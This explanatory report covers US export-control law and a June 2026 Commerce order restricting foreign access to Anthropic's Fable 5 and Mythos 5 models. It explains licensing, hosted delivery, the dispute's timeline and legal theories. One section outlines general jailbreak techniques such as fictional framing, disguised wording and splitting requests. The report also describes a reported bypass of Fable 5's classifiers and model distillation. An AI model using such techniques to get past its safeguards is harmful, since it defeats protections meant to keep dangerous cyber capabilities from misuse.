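# Export controls on frontier AI models: licensing, national-security grounds and undisclosed reasons

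## How export licensing works and how AI models are delivered

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send out of a country and who may receive it. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the goods and knowledge that help make them, away from rivals and terrorists. In the United States, the State Department licenses arms exports, and the Commerce Department handles most of the rest, including chemicals, machine tools, software and technical knowledge.

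In June 2026 Commerce sent a private letter to Anthropic, an American AI company, requiring it to get an export license before any foreign person could use two of its models. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. Judging a step like that takes some knowledge of how export licenses work and what physically happens when a person abroad uses a model.

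### The rules and what they reach

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The core of the EAR covers "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but also uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and lawyers often describe the EAR as dual-use rules. The EAR's introductory part, which CustomsMobile reproduces, extends the rules to purely civilian items as well.

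The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018, provides the legal authority for the EAR. Its policy statement, published on the federal site govinfo, allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy, and only after officials have fully considered the effect on the US economy. The listed purposes include keeping items out of foreign military programs and away from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress also wanted the system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and flexible enough to meet new threats.

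An exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. It usually is. BIS's *Part 734* covers every item in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled US content or derive from certain US technology. The main exclusions are items that another agency exclusively controls, and information and software that have already been published or that arise from fundamental research.

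An item can fall under this broad jurisdiction without needing an export license. For example, a garden chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but nobody needs a license to ship it to France. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a license unless the regulations require one. A license requirement is a rule or order that makes a particular export unlawful unless BIS has approved it.

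The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* lists five facts that determine whether a license requirement applies: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The first two are the basis for list-based controls. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a control list number (ECCN) and a technical description. The entry and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as a garden chair, are classed as EAR99.

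The remaining questions concern controls on end uses and end users. These apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so a product that is not on the control list may still need a license. The nuclear controls are typical. Under the eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, an exporter needs a license to send any item to most countries if it knows that the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in work on a nuclear explosive. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of such use, or of diversion to a user or use that the controls are meant to prevent. Practitioners call the written form of this notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related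 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

### One lathe, from classification to decision

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio has sold a computer-controlled lathe to a machine shop in Thailand. The lathe has a positioning accuracy of 4 micrometers and can turn parts 200 millimeters across.

The manufacturer starts by classifying the lathe. In the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, entry 2B201 of the control list covers lathes that can machine diameters above 35 millimeters with a positioning accuracy better than 4.5 micrometers. The lathe in this example falls outside 2B001, a separate entry for machine tools, and outside the exemptions for machines that make only gears, crankshafts and similar parts. The manufacturer may classify it alone or ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. Either way, a wrong classification does not excuse shipping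 without a license.

The entry lists two reasons for control, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism. The manufacturer then checks the Commerce Country Chart, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists license requirements by destination and reason for control. Under the nuclear column that applies to this lathe, BIS requires a license for every destination outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear-related exports. Thailand is not a member, so the manufacturer needs a license. It could ship the same lathe to Germany without one, unless there were a problem with the buyer or the intended use. Two common license exceptions, for low-value shipments and for shipments to a broad group of countries, are not available for this entry.

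Before applying for a license, the manufacturer must get a signed statement from the machine shop. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the shop certifies that neither the lathe nor any copy of it will be used in the forbidden nuclear activities, and that it will get written permission from BIS before sending the lathe on to most other countries. Applying is free. Congress said in ECRA (text on govinfo) that decisions should generally take 30 days.

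The binding time limits, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, are looser. BIS has nine days from registration to check the classification and then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to the interested departments, which for a nuclear-related item are Energy and State. These departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite a legal basis, and BIS treats one that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a series of higher committees and can reach the President. The outer limit is 90 days, not counting time when, for example, the applicant is answering questions or officials are checking on the buyer.

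Reviewers ask whether this kind of lathe suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. They consider how much the lathe would matter to a nuclear program and whether the buyer has a history of illegal procurement. The Bureau of Industry and Security also weighs intelligence on the nuclear intentions of the buyer's country, and whether that country's export controls are good enough to keep the lathe from reaching a more dangerous user.

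If BIS approves the application, the license covers the item, uses and parties listed there, subject to any conditions BIS attaches. It doesn't allow the manufacturer to sell a second lathe to another shop. BIS can revoke the license in whole or in part without notice. If BIS intends to refuse the application, it must write to the manufacturer within five days of that decision, cite the statute and regulation behind it, and describe any changes that might lead to approval. It must also give its specific reasons, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the denial is final.

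A license requirement does not stop the manufacturer from building the lathe, selling it in Michigan or exporting it to countries the requirement does not cover. It is therefore much narrower than a ban, but it prohibits the covered sale unless BIS approves it. It can also restrict domestic business, because the EAR treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

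Anyone who willfully shipped the lathe without the license could face a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison under ECRA's criminal provision, according to govinfo's *§ 4819. Penalties*. Civil penalties don't require willfulness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Penalties* page puts the maximum civil fine, as of January 15, 2025, at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can impose that fine only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing.

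Losing export privileges is the worse threat for many companies. A company under a denial order may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not join it in an export. If BIS believes a violation is under way or imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

### How a model reaches its users

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run a private copy. The weights are stored as files, so a person can copy them onto a drive or send them over a network without removing the original.

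Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on servers they own or rent, and sell hosted access. The user types a prompt on a website, or their software sends one through a programming interface (an API). Computers in a data center run the prompt through the weights and send back text or, in some products, the results of work the model has done with other software, such as a finished program. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights never leave the provider's servers in this arrangement.

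Hosting also lets the provider limit how people use the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and many add classifiers, separate programs that score prompts and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Providers can also review how customers use the service and close accounts. A person with a copy of the weights is much less restricted, because the classifiers remain on the provider's servers and someone with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

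A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as wrapping the request in fiction, disguising its wording, or breaking it into pieces that each look harmless. One jailbreak may work only for a single type of question and yield what a search engine would have found anyway, while another may open up most of what the safeguards were meant to block. Knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore little help in judging the danger. The provider of a hosted model can respond to a reported jailbreak by changing a classifier for every user at once, which is impossible for weights that are already on other people's machines.

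### From the lathe to the prompt

Which steps in the lathe example still make sense if an engineer in Bangkok, instead of a machine shop, types a question into a hosted American model through a browser?

Classifying a model is awkward because it is unclear what the item is. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that a control might cover: the weights, the dangerous content that a model can produce, and access to the running model. The weights are the most like a physical good such as a lathe, but when an engineer in Bangkok uses a model hosted in the United States, the weights stay there and only the answer is sent abroad. If the engineer asked how to build a lathe made in Ohio and got back unpublished design details, the answer would be much like a controlled export. The control list has separate entries for the technology behind such machines, and an employee in Ohio who emailed those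 details to Bangkok would probably need a license. The same details from a published textbook would be outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most prompts don't involve such details at all. Access is the hardest to classify because it looks more like a service than a thing, and Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of software on American servers.

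Destination and recipient have rough equivalents when an AI model is used over the internet. A machine shop buying a lathe gives a delivery address and signs a statement. An engineer using a model has an account and an internet address, which cheap software can make appear to be in another country. A corporate customer with a contract is closer to the machine shop, though its staff may come from a dozen countries.

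A hosted AI provider is in some respects better placed to control end use than a lathe maker, who knows what the buyer promised but can't see how the machine is used after delivery. The provider can read prompts, or have classifiers read them, and can refuse one request while granting the next. It can also cut off a user's access, whereas revoking an export license doesn't recover a lathe that has already been delivered. But users can hide their purpose in a prompt as easily as in a signed statement, and a successful jailbreak defeats the check when it is needed.

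BIS takes weeks to decide on a license application, so it can't review each prompt an engineer sends to a model and expects answered in seconds. Any license would have to cover a customer, a class of customers or the whole service, and the applicant would have to describe in advance uses that customers haven't yet thought of. Penalties would also be hard to apply. Civil fines are charged per violation, and physical shipments are easy to count, but a year of unlicensed questions from one engineer might count as one export, several thousand or none.

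## The order of June 12, 2026 and its effects

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could buy access to one, Claude Fable 5. The other, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small number of organizations that defend software and infrastructure because, by Anthropic's account, it could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts.

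Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 uses classifiers to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 users got the model without the cybersecurity blocks. At worst, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks completely.

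Officials were already uneasy about Mythos. Since April, Anthropic had been giving selected organizations an earlier version, Mythos Preview, through a program called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the program grew from 12 American launch partners to some 40 more US companies, and then to an administration-approved list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. According to the White House, officials threatened export controls over this episode, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off the telecom's access without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

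The two sides also disagree about whether the government had cleared Fable 5. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the launch and the government had not objected. Administration officials counter that Anthropic failed to "honor" a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that order set up voluntary collaboration, so it is not obvious what it required Anthropic to do.

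### From a phone call to a letter

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had raised the matter on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

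On Friday morning Bessent met with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. But an official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model.

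An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. By this account, the deadline came several hours before any license requirement existed. Some later accounts place the deadline in the letter instead.

Amodei took part in three calls with a changing group of about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not open up the model as a broader jailbreak would, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. According to the officials' account in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), at the end of the calls Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". IAPP's *The global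 implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a senior White House official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

In both accounts, Amodei disputed the danger and left the models up that afternoon. The accounts differ mainly in how they interpret this. Officials took it as a refusal, while Anthropic regarded it as a disagreement about evidence it had not yet been able to examine properly.

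President Trump personally authorized the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, had joined some of the calls. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House hearing in July the decision did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

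### The terms of the letter

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei, and it covered two items, the Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview.

Anthropic now needed a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within the same foreign country. The requirement applied equally to every destination, including Britain, Canada and China.

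The order also applied to any "foreign person" wherever located, including people living in the United States. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee, as well as any entity not organized under US law. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person, and giving her controlled technology there is a "deemed export" to Canada. Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports and made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic and most news reports wrote "foreign nationals", which is less precise because it includes permanent residents.

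Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries or be used in work for them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this section is an odd fit, because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered everyone. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for that reach, though it grants that the models' reported hacking abilities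 give the fear of diversion a factual basis. A worldwide rule would at least stop a Chinese agency from using an account in a third country, but Lutnick did not give that or any other reason for the order's scope.

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the regulation requires, but he did not say what had led officials to find it, which military use they had in mind, or why the models were riskier than others. He also did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It was therefore fair for Reuters to write that he acted because officials feared use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and for Bloomberg to write that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

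Anthropic could apply for an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants for a particular application, and Lutnick explained how to apply. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement would last "until further notice".

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not stop Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut the model down for them too because it could not tell them apart from foreign nationals in the country. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

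An internet address or payment card does not show a user's citizenship or immigration status, and blocking foreign addresses would have left foreign persons inside the United States connected. Corporate accounts were no easier to sort, because their staffs included both U.S. and foreign persons. To comply in full, Anthropic would have had to check each user's documents before answering another prompt. It could have relied on users to declare their own status, but even an innocent mistake can bring a civil fine, so Anthropic would have risked a fine for every false declaration.

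This explains a shutdown on the night of June 12 better than it would explain a permanent one. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic's position was that separating users was not feasible on short notice, so the company might have been able to do it given a few months. The explanation is also stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew every organization that had Mythos 5 and could in principle have reviewed them one at a time. But those organizations employ foreign persons, and when Commerce eased the requirement on June 26, it had to exempt the approved partners' foreign employees as well as the partners themselves.

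The government may have wanted a total shutdown. In Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei called Lutnick back on Friday night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This is one unnamed official's recollection, but it comes from the government's side and fits officials' request that afternoon to remove the models altogether. If it is right, Commerce used a rule about foreign access to get a result that the rule did not require, and Anthropic carried out the domestic part of the shutdown.

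### What the shutdown disrupted

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably includes everyone who could have used the model, since it had been out for less than four days. Paying subscribers had been promised Fable 5 at no extra cost through June 22 and lost access for most of that period. Developers who had built it into their software had to switch to another model that night. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers were left with a weaker product rather than no service.

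Customers also had a compliance problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users, and how their business would continue if a model became unavailable. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The wider financial damage is harder to quantify. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), thought the move was "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proved more than temporary.

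Many foreign-born employees at Anthropic needed the models for their work. Nearly a week after the order, many staff still had little idea why the government had acted, according to New York Times reporting that NDTV's *What To Believe?* summarizes. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. Commerce did not lift the requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees until June 26, and then only for Mythos 5.

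The order affected security teams unevenly. Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organizations, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, and some of them, including banks and technology companies, kept using Mythos Preview, which the letter did not cover. Two American companies, Cisco and the security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not, though reports differ on what happened. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the agency lost access, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that it was invited and then turned away.

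More than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They objected that the order had also taken the models from American defenders. Those defenders did lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Mythos Preview remained available, so the best-connected among them lost less than the letter might suggest. Smaller security teams outside Glasswing lost only Fable 5, whose classifiers already blocked much of the work they would have wanted it for.

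Allied governments had no warning they could act on. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain still lost access along with everyone else, and Keir Starmer's government lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials expected any rollback to apply globally. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said the ban showed the risk of relying on a few models. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify".

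### The talks up to June 25

Negotiations began on Saturday, June 13, the day after the shutdown, when Lutnick and Cairncross held calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief. Senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday and met officials at Commerce on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that those talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no agreed next step.

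According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the company's changes insufficient and pressed for more. According to press accounts at the time, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet.

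Political tensions eased faster than the order's restrictions. On June 17 Amodei and Trump attended the same roundtable at the G7 summit in France. The next day Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. On June 19, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), Trump said that the company had "behaved very responsibly".

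Commerce had still given no official explanation. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what risk his department had seen, what analysis it had done beforehand, and how these models differed from others. They wanted answers by the end of the following week (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). On June 25 both models were still offline.

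## What counts as exporting an AI model

The June 12 letter required Anthropic to cut off users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if answering a foreign person's prompt is an export. If it isn't, Anthropic could argue from the letter's literal wording that Lutnick never prohibited it, but relying on that argument would have risked the threatened criminal penalties.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. Hoefer writes that the regulations are easy to apply when someone sends a file, but harder to apply when a model answers prompts in real time. The answer depends largely on a few definitions that BIS wrote mainly for machines, technical data and ordinary software.

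### Export, release and deemed export

Section 734.13 of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, gives "export" two meanings that matter for AI. One is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, in any manner. The other, called a deemed export, is releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer became a permanent resident of Canada before moving to Seattle, releasing source code to the engineer in Seattle would count as an export to Canada.

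Sending any item abroad is an export, including software in any form, but the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. BIS expressly left out object code. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it, while object code is the version a computer executes, which people can barely read. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Seattle a working program in object code without making a deemed export, although emailing the same program to Toronto would be an export.

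In the EAR, "technology" means only information for developing, producing or using an item, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. Other information falls outside the regulations.

Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A brief look at a machine also does not necessarily release the technology needed to build one. Some commenters wanted BIS to state more explicitly that an inspection must *actually* reveal technology, but BIS thought the rule was already clear enough.

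These rules may not use all the power Congress has given BIS. BIS wrote in their opening section that they do not define the full scope of its legal authority. Whether the present regulations cover hosted access is therefore a separate question from whether BIS could rewrite them under ECRA to cover it. Most of the arguments below concern the present regulations.

### The weights

Model weights are a file. Unless the developer has published them or another exclusion applies, they are an item subject to the EAR, so transmitting them out of the United States is an export. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and nobody in the dispute seems to disagree.

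Giving model weights to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export only if the weights are technology or source code, not object code. BIS classified weights as technology in January 2025, under control list number 4E091, in a rule that it does not enforce. The Harvard Law Review also argues that an employee's direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the entire working model.

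The premise can be challenged. An engineer who opens the file sees billions of numbers and can learn almost nothing from them about how the model works. Weights resemble object code, which computers can run but people can't read. Commerce could reply that information doesn't have to be readable to be useful, since an engineer with the weights can test them, retrain them and build a better model from them. This reply is stronger for researchers who modify a model than for technicians who only keep its servers running.

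Lutnick's letter also named the "models", not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The word "models" appears in the EAR's definition of technology, but the firm traces it to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a large language model. The wording matters because a control on weights alone would have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff but almost none of its customers.

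### Access to the running model

The argument that hosted access is an export starts from the premise that the reason to control a model is what people can do with it. A foreign intelligence service can use a model to find software flaws whether it holds a copy or rents access to someone else's. On this view, if the model is controlled technology and hosted access gives the user most of the benefit of having it, then providing access should count as transferring the technology.

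Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that security officials increasingly consider that access to advanced capabilities may itself be a strategically significant transfer. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues for acting quickly: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later." That is sensible if there is a deemed export to stop, but the parties dispute whether there is one.

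A company can benefit from an item without receiving it. Suppose a French company sends steel blanks to an Ohio manufacturer, which shapes them on its own lathe and ships back the finished parts. The French company has benefited from a very accurate lathe, and the parts might need a license, but nobody has exported the lathe. Reddie draws the same distinction for hosted models, describing what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

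BIS itself reasoned this way for years. It issued three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions, on cloud computing.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. Sending the user non-public software or manuals with the service could still be an export. BIS also said that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not check on June 12, 2026.

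The second opinion, from January 2011, is listed as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinions*. It concerned cloud companies whose foreign technicians might see controlled technology that customers had stored. In a passage quoted by Export Law Blog, BIS said that the cloud company is not the "exporter", so it makes no deemed export when a foreign network administrator monitors or screens the data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, noted that no other major US export agency had yet issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

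The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, from November 2014, is the opinion closest to the Anthropic case. A company asked about an online store where customers use all the features of a program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS replied that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. The same reasoning covered certain encryption software that normally needed a license before it could go to many foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license when officials of those governments used the software on an American server.

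The 2009 opinion helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, because the company in that case told BIS that customers supplied their own data and that it could not see what they ran. Anthropic supplies the model and can read the prompts, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The 2011 opinion is about customers' technology, whereas Fable 5 is Anthropic's own. In the 2014 opinion, the provider did supply the program, but BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain when. In section 734.3, BIS also tells companies not to rely on advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

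Still, Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on all three opinions and that BIS keeps them on its website. In its 2016 rule, BIS likewise wrote that "the EAR do not control services as such", apart from two provisions, one on Americans' help with missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and another on servicing items involved in a violation. BIS added that a true export is still an export when it happens as part of a service. Calling Claude a service therefore doesn't rule out an export, but Commerce still has to show that technology or software moved.

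BIS has since extended the rule on Americans' activities to certain work for foreign military intelligence. That rule can cover a service even when there is no export, and it would seem a more natural basis for stopping a provider from serving a Chinese spy agency, but Lutnick did not cite it. However, the 2009 opinion applied the rule only to providers who know what their service will assist, which includes being aware that it will very probably do so.

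Commerce might have a stronger argument under section 734.19, which BIS added in December 2024 and which requires the same authorization for a software key as for the program it lets someone use. An account login or API key somewhat resembles such a key, because a customer can't use Fable 5 without one. But BIS seems to have had in mind customers with their own copies of the software. Its example was a company that lawfully received software, later became subject to restrictions, and then needed a new key. An API key identifies a customer to a server and doesn't unlock a program that the customer has, so the comparison is plausible but far from certain.

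The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which fall under a separate statute, already extend to some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review notes. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a commentary on the 2014 opinion, warned that an American provider with a user in Iran might break US sanctions by exporting a service, even if it exported no software. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can use the Treasury's approach to broaden the meaning of "release".

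The objections are strongest for foreign persons inside the United States. Nothing leaves the country when a Canadian in Seattle types a prompt, so Commerce can treat her use as an export only if there is a release, and she never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her exchange with the model as a release, and concludes that without one Commerce had no authority to cut off her access. For users abroad, the model's answer does leave the country, but then the answer would be the export, and Commerce would have to show that it contains something controlled.

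If Commerce is right about access, its position affects many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment, particularly if its tools find software vulnerabilities.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If this works well enough, the rival gets much of what the controls were meant to keep from it, without touching the original weights. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access to a model carries this risk and is therefore equivalent to a release of the technology behind it.

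Anthropic would have trouble dismissing the danger of distillation, because it has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted its models' abilities this way, and Fable 5 launched with a classifier to detect it. Concern about distillation may also have influenced the order. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could distill it, but the report has only one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

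The best textual support for the argument is the definition of release, which includes "visual or other inspection" that reveals technology. In 2016 BIS gave inspection by touch and by hearing as examples of "other" inspection. Probing a model with a million carefully chosen prompts might also count as inspection and, if successful, reveals a good deal about how the model behaves.

It is unclear whether a distillation campaign reveals *technology*, because the rival's new model has its own weights, which imitate the original's behavior, perhaps imperfectly. Commerce could answer that technology is information, not a particular file, and that a company that works out a design by measuring a finished part has still obtained the design. That answer seems fair, but it covers only campaigns that succeed. Helping a user with a spreadsheet reveals no technology, and the mere ability to run a distillation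 campaign is the kind of potential access that BIS excluded in 2016.

Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled person can sometimes do the latter, slowly and with difficulty, yet BIS chose to leave object code out of the deemed export rule. By that logic, hosted access should not count as a release just because someone might distill the model. A foreign employee who receives object code even has a complete working copy, which a user of Claude never has. But the comparison holds only inside the United States, because object code sent abroad is an export like any other software.

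In 2016 BIS decided that when a hacker uses a password to take technology from a database, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting victim. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that disguises its accounts and distills Claude would be responsible for the release. Anthropic's position would be worse if it gave out accounts knowing what the customer planned, because section 734.19 requires authorization to hand over passwords or similar information knowing that an unauthorized release will follow. So the distillation argument gives Commerce some basis for acting against known or suspected distillers, but not much for cutting off every foreign user.

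### Individual answers

Rozenshtein has proposed a theory that avoids the problem of release. The EAR define technology to include "information necessary" for the "development" or "use" of items they cover, and his examples of such items are equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer may contain such information. If it does, the provider transmits technology out of the country when it sends the answer to a user abroad, and releases technology in writing when it sends the answer to a foreign person in the United States. Harvard Law Review accepts that an answer is "obviously released to a user".

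For a particular dangerous answer, the most persuasive theory is that the answer itself is the export. This theory treats the model as a new way of producing technical information, and the existing rules still determine which information needs a license. It also explains why a jailbreak would matter, since a classifier that blocks dangerous answers prevents the export and a jailbreak allows it. If hosted access is itself the export, Anthropic exports Fable 5 every time a foreigner uses it, however good its safeguards are.

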